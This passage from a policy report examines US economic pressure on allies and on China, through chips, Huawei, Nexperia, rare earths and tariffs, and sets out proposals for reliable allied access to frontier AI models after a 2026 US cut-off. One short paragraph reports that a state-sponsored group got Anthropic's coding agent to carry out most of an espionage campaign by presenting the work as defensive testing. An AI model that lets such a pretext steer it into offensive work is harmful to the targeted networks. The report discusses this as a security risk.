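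President Reagan decided within months that Japan was not keeping its word. In April 1987 he imposed 100 percent tariffs on Japanese goods worth about $300 million a year, including some computers, televisions and power tools. He left out chips, which American computer makers needed. The tariffs on about $135 million of these goods were a penalty for dumping chips in other countries, and he lifted them in two steps by November. The tariffs on the remaining $165 million stayed until the two countries signed a new agreement in 1991. Foreign companies' share of the Japanese market passed 20 percent at the end of 1992.

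Japan did not retaliate. The United States was its protector and its largest customer, and the tariffs were small compared with its total exports. Reagan could also lift them in stages as Japan complied, which is hard to do with a ban.

The agreement also hurt other countries. Memory prices rose, and the European Community complained under the world trade rules of the time that Japan was in effect restricting exports to Europe. A panel agreed in 1988. Samsung of South Korea, which was not bound by the agreement, gained customers.

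### Huawei and the 5G networks

Huawei, a Chinese company, was the leading supplier of equipment for 5G networks. American officials argued that the Chinese government could order it to spy on those networks or disrupt them. Australia excluded the company from its 5G networks in August 2018. The United States warned other allies that it might share less intelligence with them if they used Huawei equipment.

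The warnings did not at first persuade Britain. In January 2020 it decided to let Huawei supply up to 35 percent of the less sensitive parts of its networks. In May the US Commerce Department barred chipmakers anywhere from using American technology to make chips designed by Huawei unless they had a licence. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre concluded that it could no longer vouch for equipment that Huawei would have to build with substitute parts. On 14 July the government told operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of the year, and by the end of 2027 to remove what they had already installed. It expected this to delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion.

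Washington thus got its way by changing what Huawei could build. It had some help from British politics, since many Conservative members of Parliament already opposed the January decision and relations with Beijing were worsening over Hong Kong. Germany moved more slowly. In July 2024 its operators agreed to remove Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese supplier, from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026, and to replace the software that manages the rest of those networks by the end of 2029.

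Allies could comply with demands to give up Huawei because Ericsson of Sweden and Nokia of Finland made comparable equipment. British operators that did so paid more and waited longer, but they still built 5G networks.

### Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking tools

When the United States restricted sales of chipmaking tools to China in October 2022, American toolmakers complained that Dutch and Japanese competitors would take their customers. Officials from the three governments reached an unpublished understanding in Washington in January 2023. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment on 23 July. The Netherlands did the same for some of ASML's advanced machines on 1 September, and neither country's rules named China.

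The allies shared some of Washington's concerns about China's armed forces, but Washington could also act without them because it had authority over machines with American parts. In October 2023 it applied that authority to some older ASML machines that the Dutch rules did not cover. The Dutch government took over the licensing of those machines in September 2024. That December the Commerce Department greatly expanded its controls on foreign-made tools but exempted countries with comparable controls, including the Netherlands and Japan.

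The two allies therefore gave the US government most of what it wanted and kept the right to license their own companies. Keeping that right had some practical value, because ASML could deal with Dutch officials who answered to the Dutch parliament. Neither country has abandoned its controls, and the Dutch widened theirs again in 2025.

### Nexperia, 2025 to 2026

Nexperia, a Dutch company based in Nijmegen, makes simple chips that carmakers use in enormous numbers. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, bought it between 2018 and 2020. In December 2024 the US Commerce Department put Wingtech on its Entity List, a list of organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. The restriction reached Nexperia in September 2025, when the department's Affiliates Rule extended it to companies at least half owned by a listed firm, according to Morgan Lewis' *Dutch and German regulators scrutinize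 Nexperia transactions amid US export pressures* (2025).

On 30 September 2025, the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the 1952 Goods Availability Act. His order let the state stop Nexperia from moving production out of Europe's reach. A few days later, an Amsterdam court suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who also controlled Wingtech, and put nearly all of Nexperia's shares under an administrator.

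Whether Washington caused the Dutch government's intervention at Nexperia is disputed. Dutch News' *US officials had warned about "problematic" Nexperia in June* (2025) quotes minutes of a 12 June meeting at which American officials told the Dutch that it was "almost certain that the CEO will have to be replaced". Karremans told parliament that no other country had put pressure on him. But van Gerven (2025) points out in *Dutch government intervened to safeguard continuity of Nexperia* that the ministry acted one day after it became clear that the American restrictions would apply to the company.

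The Dutch also had reasons of their own. Zhang had told Nexperia to buy $200 million of silicon wafers from another of his companies, about three times what it needed. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* explains that the minister's order played no part in the court's decision. But the American Affiliates Rule clearly shaped the minister's decision, even if nobody in Washington ordered it. The most revealing evidence is the ministry's statement, in the Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), that it had been working from the first day to secure Nexperia's exemption from the rule.

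China responded in early October by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites. This seriously threatened carmakers because about 70 percent of the company's shipments had come from a plant in Dongguan, according to a Chinese manager quoted in Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. Chip supplies resumed after Trump and Xi made a wider trade deal, in which China promised to allow the exports again and Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, calling the suspension a constructive step.

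Nexperia is still in trouble in December 2026. The court ordered an investigation on 11 February (ClickOrlando, *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*, 2026) and found that the Chinese and European parts of the business had split. In July the Chinese and Dutch governments agreed to encourage the companies to settle (Wang, *China, Netherlands urge Nexperia talks as Wingtech warns of 1H loss*, 2026). The companies have not settled. Wingtech is suing in China for 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion), and Nexperia wants $2 billion from Wingtech and three other defendants for allegedly building a rival supply chain (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026). In November the Amsterdam court told Wingtech to withdraw its Chinese claims or face penalties of up to €300 million (Yicai Global, *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch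 Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*).

China punished the Netherlands for acting in line with American policy. The two producer states later eased the pressure through a deal they made for their own reasons. An ally that tightened its rules on AI models to please Washington could end up in the same position.

### Rare earths

Rare earths are a group of metals used in magnets, motors and electronics. China mines most of them and refines nearly all. Chinese shipments to Japan largely stopped in September 2010, during a dispute over Japan's arrest of a fishing boat captain. Beijing denied imposing an embargo.

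Japan responded by investing in Lynas, an Australian rare earths producer, building up stocks and redesigning products to use less rare earth material. Over about a decade it cut China's share of its supply from around 90 percent to around 60 percent. It also joined the United States and the EU in challenging China's export quotas at the World Trade Organization (WTO). They won in 2014, and China dropped the quotas the next year. The quotas remained in force for most of the case.

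China used the same advantage against the United States in 2025. In April, as Trump was raising tariffs, it began requiring export licences for several rare earths, and some European car factories soon had to stop production for lack of magnets. It widened the controls in October. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, it paused that expansion for a year but kept the April licensing system. On 9 November 2026 China extended the pause by only two months, to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). It later extended until 27 January a separate pause on limits on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States, as Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* reports.

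China got results because American factories needed the metals within weeks and had no other supplier. It could also risk damaging its relations with Washington more easily than any ally that depends on the United States. The April controls also affected American allies, although they had not started the dispute.

### American tariffs after the court rulings

In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down Trump's largest tariffs. He had imposed them under a 1977 law on economic emergencies, which the court held does not authorise any tariffs. The administration has since been rebuilding them under other laws. *New Section 301 tariffs target China, EU and 12 other trade partners* (Almazora, 2026) reports that federal courts have cut back the programme twice in 2026.

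The two laws that now matter most are Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 and Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962. Section 301 covers foreign practices that the United States finds unreasonable or discriminatory. Section 232 covers imports that threaten national security. The president can impose duties under Section 232 after the Commerce Department has investigated (Council on Foreign Relations, *A Guide to Trump's Section 232 Tariffs, in Maps*).

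| Legal basis | What the administration has done | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency law of 1977 | Wide tariffs on most countries in 2025 | Struck down in February |
| Section 301, forced labour | 10 to 12.5 percent on goods from more than 60 countries | Took effect on 24 July |
| Section 301, excess capacity | Proposed tariffs on 14 economies | Nothing takes effect before a hearing on 25 January 2027 |
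| Section 232, semiconductors | 25 percent on a narrow group of advanced chips | Took effect in January, with a wider tariff threatened |

In November the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR, 2026) determined that 14 economies, including the EU, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, produce more manufactured goods than their markets can absorb, and that this harms American commerce. The proposed tariffs on those four would be capped at 15 percent, the level in their existing trade deals, according to Reuters' *US proposes tariffs over excess production* (2026). China's tariff would be 20 percent, or 40 percent if its truce with Washington collapses. Jamieson Greer, the trade representative, said that partners already knew what was coming and that much of it was "baked in".

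The rulings have slowed the tariffs but not ended them. Under the emergency law, Trump could announce a rate and collect it within days. The excess-capacity investigation took eight months, and affected governments can still argue against the result in January. Export controls have no equivalent check, as Lutnick's letter showed, so an ally now has less legal protection against losing an AI model than against a tariff on its cars.

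### Tariffs on the chips that run AI

The 25 percent tariff on chips does not apply to anything imported for American data centres. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, calculates that importers paid little or no tariff on $143.2 billion worth of computer processing units brought into the country in the first half of 2026. If the tariff had applied to all of these units, it would have cost importers about $36 billion. Most of the units come from Taiwan and other partners, and American AI companies would have passed some of the cost on to customers, including foreign ones.

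The exemption may not last. A review that could end it was due on 1 July but was still unpublished in late August (Stan, 2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*). In September Lutnick said he was planning a broad semiconductor tariff that would exempt companies committing to manufacture in the United States (Law360, *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*). In early December, after a ceremony at TSMC's site in Arizona, Trump spoke of tariffs of up to 300 percent on companies without American factories.

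Tariffs and export controls can work against each other, as South Korea's position shows. Lee (2026), in *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire*, reports that Solidigm, a subsidiary of the memory maker SK Hynix, planned to spend about $45 billion on two factories in New York State, funded partly by expected revenue from an expanded plant in Dalian, China. Washington did not grant the licences to ship American equipment to Dalian, and Solidigm cancelled the New York factories. SK Hynix is still building a $4 billion site in Indiana that will package memory for AI chips, with mass production planned for late 2029.

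The USTR also complained that two Korean companies hold more than 70 percent of the market for DRAM, the main type of computer memory. Korean officials could instead see that share as leverage over American AI developers. The proposed tariffs would leave out chips because Section 232 already covers them (안, 2026, *반도체·車, '과잉생산' 지목됐지만 이번 관세선 빠져*). If the January hearing changes nothing, Korean exporters of other goods will face tariffs over a complaint that is partly about memory chips.

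### The EU's trade deal and its digital rules

In the summer of 2025 Trump threatened the EU with a 30 percent tariff. The EU approved retaliation against €93 billion of American goods, then suspended it when the two sides agreed on 15 percent. Their joint statement of 21 August 2025 caps American tariffs on most European goods at that rate, and extends the cap to any national-security tariff on European chips. The EU also said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips, which the US would try to make available once European security rules matched its own. Neither side can enforce this political statement in court, but the 15 percent cap has survived the Supreme Court's ruling and reappears in the November proposals.

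The two sides also agreed to address "unjustified digital trade barriers" without settling which barriers those were. The administration means chiefly the digital taxes of individual countries and two EU laws: the Digital Markets Act, which restrains the largest online platforms, and the Digital Services Act, which covers harmful content. The dispute grew sharper in the summer of 2026:

- 15 June: Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on French wine unless France dropped its 3 percent tax on large digital companies.
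- 26 June: He extended the threat to imports from any EU country planning such a tax, as Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs* reports.
- 21 July: Members of Congress urged a Section 301 investigation of the two EU laws, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*.
- 23 July: The European Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act.
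- 24 July: Trump announced a Section 301 investigation and predicted "a substantial TARIFF", write Superville and Binkley (2026), in *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*.

Greer complained that the EU's various fines on Google alone exceeded 2 percent of the EU budget, more than many member states pay in. The Commission imposed the fine after finding that Google favoured its own services in search results and stopped app developers from telling users about cheaper offers elsewhere. Both accounts of the fine appear in *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？* (冯, 2026). Yan Guangpu, a trade consultant quoted there, observes that Section 301 lets Washington widen a dispute about platforms so that it harms European exporters with no connection to technology.

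It is unclear how far the July investigation has gone. The November tariff proposals come from the separate inquiry into excess capacity. A fine on an American developer under the EU's AI Act would probably bring the same response as the Google fine, which had nothing to do with that law.

Such threats have worked before. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its new digital services tax. Canada dropped the tax two days later, hours before the first payments were due, and the talks resumed.

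### Has Washington traded models for concessions?

The timing of events in June 2026 gives reason to suspect that Washington was using access to the models as leverage. Trump threatened tariffs on French wine three days after Lutnick's letter, and the EU signed up to Pax Silica while Fable 5 was offline. If so, a concession on taxes or regulation might have restored access.

There are documented links between technology and trade terms, but none of them is about access to a model:

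| Link | Evidence | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| American chips in return for stricter European security rules | The joint statement of August 2025 | Chips |
| Export restrictions as a penalty for digital taxes and rules | Trump's public threat of 25 August 2025, not known to have been carried out | Chips and "Highly Protected Technology" |
| Cooperation with Britain in return for trade concessions | Press reports in December 2025 that Washington had paused a technology agreement over food standards and Britain's digital tax | Joint work on AI, nuclear energy and quantum computing |
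| American chips in return for Emirati security measures and investment | Public agreements and licences in 2025 | Chips and data centres |

Trump's threat of August 2025 is the closest parallel. He made it four days after the joint statement, and the term "Highly Protected Technology" could easily include a frontier model. Ten months before the letter to Anthropic, the president had already thought of withholding technology to punish digital regulation.

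The events of June 2026 do not fit the pattern of governments exchanging concessions, however. Lutnick's letter went to a company and contained no demands of any foreign government. The controls ended on the same day for every country, whether or not it had conceded anything. France still had its digital tax when Fable 5 came back. The concessions on record came from Anthropic, which promised American officials earlier access to its models. Similarly, no one has reported that Britain made any trade concession in October, when the White House let developers share unreleased models with AISI again.

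Axios describes the restrictions as part of a "transactional approach to alliances". In the interview it quotes, Trump blamed Europe's weakness in AI on its own choices and criticised Britain for not drilling in the North Sea, but he did not name anything he wanted in exchange for access. In July the EU insisted that its laws were not negotiable, which suggests that its officials expected someone to ask for concessions on them. That is an inference, and the public record would not show a private request. The available evidence shows that Washington has traded chips for concessions and has threatened to do so with other technology, but it does not document any exchange of model access for a tariff or regulatory concession.

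### World trade law

The WTO's agreement on goods, the GATT, generally forbids members from restricting exports through quotas, bans or licences. Chips are goods, so American limits on selling them to an ally fall under this rule unless an exception applies. Other WTO members won a complaint against China's rare earth export restrictions under the same rule.

A hosted model is harder to classify under trade law because the customer receives no object. If a hospital in Lyon sends questions to a server in Virginia, most trade lawyers would call this a computer service supplied across a border, which would fall under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). The main GATS commitments concern how a country treats foreign services and their suppliers, so they would help Anthropic if France shut it out of the French market. But the GATS has no general ban on restricting exports of services,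 so it does not clearly help a French customer if the United States stops Anthropic from serving them.

A French company that sells Americans its own product built on Fable 5 would have a better argument, because it is a foreign supplier and losing the model would put it at a disadvantage to American competitors in the United States. Model weights sent abroad on a disk might count as goods. No WTO panel has ruled on either point.

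Even a strong complaint would face a defence under the security exceptions. Both agreements let a member take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including during a war or "other emergency in international relations". The United States has long argued that each country alone decides whether the exception applies, but WTO panels disagree. In 2019 a panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia held that it could check whether an emergency exists and whether the measure has a plausible connection to it. In 2022 panels rejected the American defence of Trump's tariffs on steel and aluminium, finding no such emergency.

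Washington could make a better case for restricting a model that finds software flaws, since Chinese and Russian intelligence services do attack American networks. An ally would reply that cutting off a hospital in Lyon has little to do with that danger. Either side could win, but a win for the ally might achieve nothing. The United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which has lacked enough judges to hear cases since December 2019. A country that loses before a panel can therefore leave the dispute unresolved by appealing, as the United States did over steel.

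The WTO dispute process is also too slow for this purpose. A government must normally spend 60 days in consultations before it can ask for a panel. Lutnick's licence requirement lasted 18 days, and WTO rulings do not usually compensate for past losses.

### The Anti-Coercion Instrument

The EU adopted its own tool in 2023, partly because China had blocked Lithuanian goods after Lithuania let Taiwan open an office under its own name. The Anti-Coercion Instrument applies when a foreign government uses or threatens measures affecting trade or investment to make the EU or a member state change a decision. It works in stages:

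1. The Commission examines the case, normally for no more than four months.
2. Member states decide by qualified majority whether it amounts to coercion, normally within eight weeks. One or two governments cannot veto the decision.
3. The EU tries to settle the matter by negotiation.
4. If that fails, the Commission can propose countermeasures, including tariffs, limits on foreign services, exclusion from public contracts and restrictions on exports.

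The instrument is the EU's best answer to having nothing similar to withhold. The EU could respond to the loss of a model by restricting American banks or cloud companies, since it is a very large customer of both. But Europeans depend on many of those services, and Washington could retaliate. In January 2026, when Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries over Greenland, Macron urged the EU to use the instrument. Trump withdrew the threat within days. European pressure may have helped, though share prices had also fallen and NATO's secretary general had offered a way out. The EU is not known to have ever used the instrument.

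No allied government appears to have explained why it did not turn to the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument or the WTO in June 2026. Part of the answer is legal, since coercion under the instrument requires a demand and Lutnick had made none of the EU. Trump's threat against French wine that same week fits the definition much better. The instrument's first two stages can also take about six months, and Fable 5 was back in less than three weeks. In addition, the Commission still wanted access to Mythos.

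### When allies comply, bargain or retaliate

| Dispute | American pressure | What the other side did |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, chips, 1987 | 100 percent tariffs on $300 million of goods | Complied over several years |
| Britain, Huawei, 2020 | Warnings about intelligence, then a ban on supplying Huawei with chips | Reversed its policy within two months of the ban |
| Netherlands and Japan, chipmaking tools, 2023 | American authority over tools with American parts | Adopted their own controls and later got an exemption |
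| Canada, digital tax, 2025 | An end to trade talks | Dropped the tax within two days |
| EU, general tariffs, 2025 | A threatened rate of 30 percent | Prepared retaliation, then settled for 15 |
| China, rare earths, 2025 | Tariffs and wider export controls | Retaliated until both sides paused |
| Allies, AI models, 2026 | Loss of access, with no demand | Asked for access back, mostly in private |

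Allies complied fastest when Washington made a specific demand and meeting it did them little harm compared with the threat. Canada, for example, gave up a tax it had not yet collected, and Britain had other suppliers of 5G equipment. Allies bargained when they controlled something Washington needed, as the Dutch did with ASML, and they usually won a milder version of the American policy.

Allies rarely retaliate against each other in technology disputes, though they do so more often over ordinary goods. In 2018 the EU answered American steel tariffs with tariffs on American whiskey and motorcycles. European governments defied the United States over the Soviet gas pipeline in 1982, when the factories supplying the equipment were on their own territory. China retaliated successfully in 2025 by restricting exports of a material that American industry could not replace quickly. Allies without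 a substitute or a comparable chokepoint have mostly had to ask for concessions.

Seven disputes cannot establish much more than that. They are the famous ones, so they leave out threats that worked quietly or that an ally quietly ignored. They are also not independent, since four grew out of the rivalry between the United States and China and five took place under the same president. Most of the outcomes have more than one plausible cause. If Britain dropped Huawei mainly because of Hong Kong and its own members of Parliament, the case is little evidence of how well American pressure works.

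The June 2026 withdrawal also differs from all the others in the table because Washington did not ask the allies for anything. Japan could import more chips and Canada could drop a tax to settle their disputes, but Washington offered Britain and France no way to get the models back by changing their policies.

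## Proposals for access that allies can rely on

Allies had no agreement to invoke when Washington cut off their access in June 2026. Several authors have since proposed terms that allies could negotiate in advance, but Washington could still withdraw access after promising it. It will probably keep a promise only while breaking it would do the United States more harm than good, so a good proposal makes breaking the promise more harmful or gives officials less reason to do it.

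A government could break one existing promise of access with almost no consequences. Security ministers from the Five Eyes countries, including the United States, met in Sydney on 25 and 26 August 2026. Their joint statement, *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (Australian Department of Home Affairs, 2026), includes a commitment to "timely access to frontier models". Six days later Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to American organisations only, and that month the White House asked developers to keep new models from British testers. Neither action violated the wording of the statement, which named no model, date or recipient.

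The June order did more harm to Washington's own interests, partly by accident, because American customers also lost access to the models. That harm gives allies some protection, which they will lose once developers can sort users by nationality.

### The security case for a short list of users

Washington has good reasons to limit who can use the most capable models. In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt list three ways a hostile government or criminal group could obtain these models' capabilities: stealing the weights, gaining unauthorised access, or training another model on their answers (distillation).

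A foreign customer of a hosted model holds no weights that a thief could steal. *Sovereignty through managed dependence* (Merchant, 2026), a report on Australia's options, notes that a developer can instead physically transfer a closed model into a classified facility. This protects the ally against a sudden cut-off, but it also gives spies a second place from which to steal the weights.

Misuse of accounts is harder to prevent. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how the state-sponsored group that Anthropic caught in 2025 tricked the company's coding agent by presenting the work as defensive security testing. The agent then did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the espionage campaign's tactical work. A programme for allied defenders would be vulnerable to the same lie, perhaps from an intruder using a real defender's login.

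Companies can distill a model by training their own on its answers, without breaking into the developer's systems. On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Developers do commonly use it, and it is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' answers to build competitors.

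People disagree about how much distillation has helped China. An American official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, every new customer of a restricted model is a possible route to a Chinese copy. A developer can limit queries, but a defender also sends many when checking a large program for flaws. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) call hostile distillation "profoundly difficult to stop".

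These dangers justify limiting the strongest models to a short list of users, but they do not by themselves justify excluding all foreign users. An intruder can steal a login from a bank in Ohio as well as from one in Lyon. But American officials can inspect the Ohio bank and prosecute its staff, so allies that want a place on the list have to offer checks and penalties that the American government trusts.

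### Graduated restriction

Rasser (2026) proposes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Congress create an independent agency to review frontier models, with CAISI as its technical core. The agency would examine each model for 30 days before release. If someone later reported an acute threat, the agency would take up to 72 hours to check the claim against its earlier tests, and could then order a temporary remedy. The order would lapse unless the agency issued a written determination within 30 days. Courts could review the outcome.

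The remedy would depend on what the agency found:

| Finding | Remedy |
|---|---|
| A narrow way round the safeguards | A patch, and monitoring |
| Moderate help to people misusing the model | Conditions on use, fewer users and more detailed logs |
| A high-risk capability behind safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions and controlled access while the developer fixes the problem |
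| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order and a classified review |

Under this system, the agency would have had an answer on the Amazon report by about Monday 15 June. If it had found, as Anthropic later did, that other models could reproduce the report's one working exploit, it would probably have ordered a patch. Fable 5 would then have stayed on sale while Anthropic trained a better classifier.

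However, a more worried agency could have imposed temporary restrictions for up to 30 days. The June restrictions lasted 18 days, so the time limit alone would have changed nothing. Allies would have benefited from the duty to check the claim first and then choose a remedy that fitted it.

The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) proposes a process based on existing practice in software security. The government would confidentially tell the developer about a flaw and set a fixed period for repairing it. The developer would also get written notice, a chance to respond and a way to appeal. Anthropic had its new classifier ready within 18 days, so a repair period of three weeks would have been enough in June. The main risk of this approach is that anyone else who knew how to exploit the flaw could have done so in the meantime.

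Rasser's agency would need far more money than CAISI has. CAISI has about 30 staff and has received about $30 million since 2024, roughly a tenth of what its British counterpart spends. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that a properly equipped CAISI would cost $84 million a year. Developers would also have to accept a compulsory review, though Rasser expects most of it to run alongside their own tests.

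In return, allies would recognise American security evaluations, and the United States would recognise theirs. Common test standards would come next, with aligned export controls as a distant aim. Rasser argues that most allied institutes lack the computing power, access and cleared staff to review frontier models themselves. That is true, though less so of Britain. Since nearly all the models are American, mutual recognition would mostly mean allies accepting American results.

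The proposal has two gaps for allies. Rasser does not suggest consulting them before a restriction, so they would learn of it from the written findings. Rasser also does not say that Congress should remove the export-law power that Lutnick used. If that power remained, a commerce secretary could bypass the new agency with another letter.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in Congress on 23 July, also provides for graduated steps, but for a different purpose. According to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*, it would let the Department of Homeland Security slow or shut down models that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, if their developers earn at least $500 million from the technology. Monique Bhargava, a lawyer interviewed in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*,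 says the main concern is AI that stops responding to human control.

The bill would give the US government one more way to turn off a model that allies use. Allies have more to fear from an order that applies only to foreigners, because shutting down a malfunctioning model would affect Americans as well, and officials would hesitate to cut off American hospitals.

### Priority access for defenders

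Ee and Kraprayoon propose "differential access", a term they introduced in a 2025 report for shaping access to AI so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. Everyone can use the weaker models. The developer vets and monitors users of more dangerous models. Only a few organisations can use the most dangerous models, but these still include some defenders.

Woodward and Rogoyski propose that national cyber agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and incident response teams in allied states should keep access even when a government closes a model to the public. OpenAI has similarly said it will open its programme for vetted defenders to allied democracies over time.

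In June, this rule would have protected any allied defenders who already had Mythos 5. It would also have put allied agencies on Lutnick's exemption list of 26 June. ENISA might have started its tests in June instead of September. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt cite a British government estimate that models' cyber capabilities are doubling every four months. At that rate they grow by about two-thirds in three months, so that delay mattered more than it would for most software. But ordinary hospitals and companies in allied countries would still have lost Fable 5.

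Defenders who are allowed to use a model also need the money and staff to make use of it. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt put the cost of running Mythos at about 25 times that of smaller models. A hospital must also test each repair before installing it on machines that run all day, and many lack the staff to do this. Ee and Kraprayoon therefore want governments to decide which defenders need help most, pay for tools that suit them, and send engineers to install those tools. One American programme to build automatic repair tools for hospitals is costing more than $40 million.

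Allied governments would have to vet the organisations on the list, protect their logins and report any leak quickly. A single careless partner could expose the model to an attacker, so Washington has reason to keep the list short and allies have reason to nominate only organisations they can supervise.

Allies could avoid some of this by letting the United States run the model for them. At an allied power company's request, American testers would use the model to attack the company's network and report the weaknesses, without giving the company access to the model. This would be safer for the developer, but it would give a foreign government a detailed list of the ally's unrepaired flaws.

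Any priority scheme is vulnerable to whoever controls the list. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes uncertainty outside the administration about how its "trusted partner" programme works. RUSI asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what recourse an excluded organisation has. Without answers, allied defenders who gain a place on the list could easily lose it.

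A permanent list could also lead to foreigners getting weaker products. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) warns that different countries may receive different versions of the same American model. American companies did something similar in the 1990s, when they sold weakened encryption abroad. An ally can guard against getting a weaker version by asking for the same one that comparable American defenders use, as Merchant recommends for Australia. Chatham House also warns that a scheme for selected countries will worry those left out.

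### Continuity guarantees

Energy importers and armed forces already plan for suppliers failing to deliver. Most members of the International Energy Agency must hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports. The United States has arrangements with several allies that let each side ask the other to prioritise its urgent defence orders.

Woodward and Rogoyski propose that allies seek standing assurances of this kind for frontier models. These would consist of published criteria for restricting a model, consultation beforehand, exemptions for allies, and remedies if access ends anyway. They also propose that the packages of chips, cloud services and models that Washington is promoting abroad include enforceable guarantees and a right to buy a fallback.

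Published criteria would have shown allied governments in June what Anthropic had to fix. Consultation would have let British testers comment on the Amazon report before Lutnick acted on it.

Even if the letter had exempted every NATO member, Anthropic would probably have shut the model down for everyone, because it could not have separated British users from Chinese ones in time. To make an exemption for allies work, a developer needs a tested way to recognise allied users before any order arrives. The simplest would be to set up separate accounts for organisations that an allied government has already verified.

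A notice period would have made the biggest difference. If Commerce had been required to give allies 30 days' notice on 12 June, the restriction would have been due to start on 12 July, but Lutnick lifted it 12 days before that, on 30 June. The British-American nuclear agreement of 1958 is a precedent, since it requires a year's notice even though the technology is very dangerous.

The United States would almost certainly insist on an exception for emergencies, though, and Lutnick presented the June order as a matter of national security. The guarantee's value would then depend on who decides what counts as an emergency. If the United States decides alone, it can call the next case an emergency and skip the notice. A fixed limit on emergency orders, such as a maximum of ten days without allied agreement, would be more useful to allies than a long notice period with an open exception.

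Remedies are also hard to design. Congress would have to approve money to compensate foreign users, and a developer is unlikely to accept liability for obeying its own government. Allies could instead suspend something of their own while the restriction lasted. The EU, for instance, could make its stated intention to buy $40 billion of American chips conditional on continued access to models. Unlike a lawsuit, this would put pressure on Washington within weeks and would not depend on an American court.

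Companies can make promises too. RUSI points to Microsoft's pledge to European customers to go to court if any government orders it to suspend their services. A similar pledge would have obliged Anthropic to challenge Lutnick's letter in court while it negotiated, but the models would have stayed available only if a judge had quickly blocked the order.

Woodward and Rogoyski expect Washington to ask for limits on cooperation with China, security commitments and purchases of American technology in exchange for a guarantee of access, much as it asked of the Emirates. They also doubt that any assurance can be fully credible. Europe built Galileo despite its long alliance with the United States, and an AI model belongs to a private company that has duties to shareholders and creditors as well as to its home government.

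### Making a withdrawal expensive

Merchant, a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, puts less trust in the wording of a promise and more in what Washington would lose by breaking it. The report, published in August by the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, recommends that Australia negotiate with three parties at once:

- The US government would sign a Technology Prosperity Deal, a framework for cooperation on new technologies.
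- American developers would sign memoranda on access to their best models.
- American data-centre companies could build in Australia only if they committed themselves to running models for Australian users.

Australia would aim for access to the same capabilities that American users have, plus secure domestic computing for sensitive work. Merchant expects the resulting ties to make it politically harder to cut Australia off.

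The deal with the US government is the least convincing part. Britain, Japan and South Korea already had Technology Prosperity Deals in June, and none of them got an exemption. Memoranda with developers would not have overridden Lutnick's letter either. Computing facilities in Australia would have helped only if a usable model was running there under Australian control. Merchant points out that Washington could try to direct the American companies that will run most of these facilities, including the government's A$2 billion Top Secret cloud, due in 2027.

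Merchant's stronger idea is to build up assets that the United States would miss. Australia could process more gallium, a metal used in some chips, as an alternative to Chinese supply. It could offer land and energy for data centres that train American models. Its new AI safety institute could specialise in judging the AI capabilities of hostile states, which would be more useful to Washington than another general testing laboratory.

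If an American developer were training its next model in Australia, an order against foreign access could disrupt the developer's own work, and Washington would have to plan for Australia's reaction. That would be a deterrent, but Merchant accepts that none of these assets gives Australia enough leverage today. Mines and data centres also take years to build, and a smaller ally without minerals or spare energy could not copy the plan.

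### A joint control regime

Allies would be safest from a sudden order if they helped decide which models to restrict. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* proposes a coalition of like-minded countries that together control the essential parts of the AI supply chain. Its members would agree on access standards, safety requirements and coordinated export controls. Until the coalition exists, a transatlantic working group could handle disputes.

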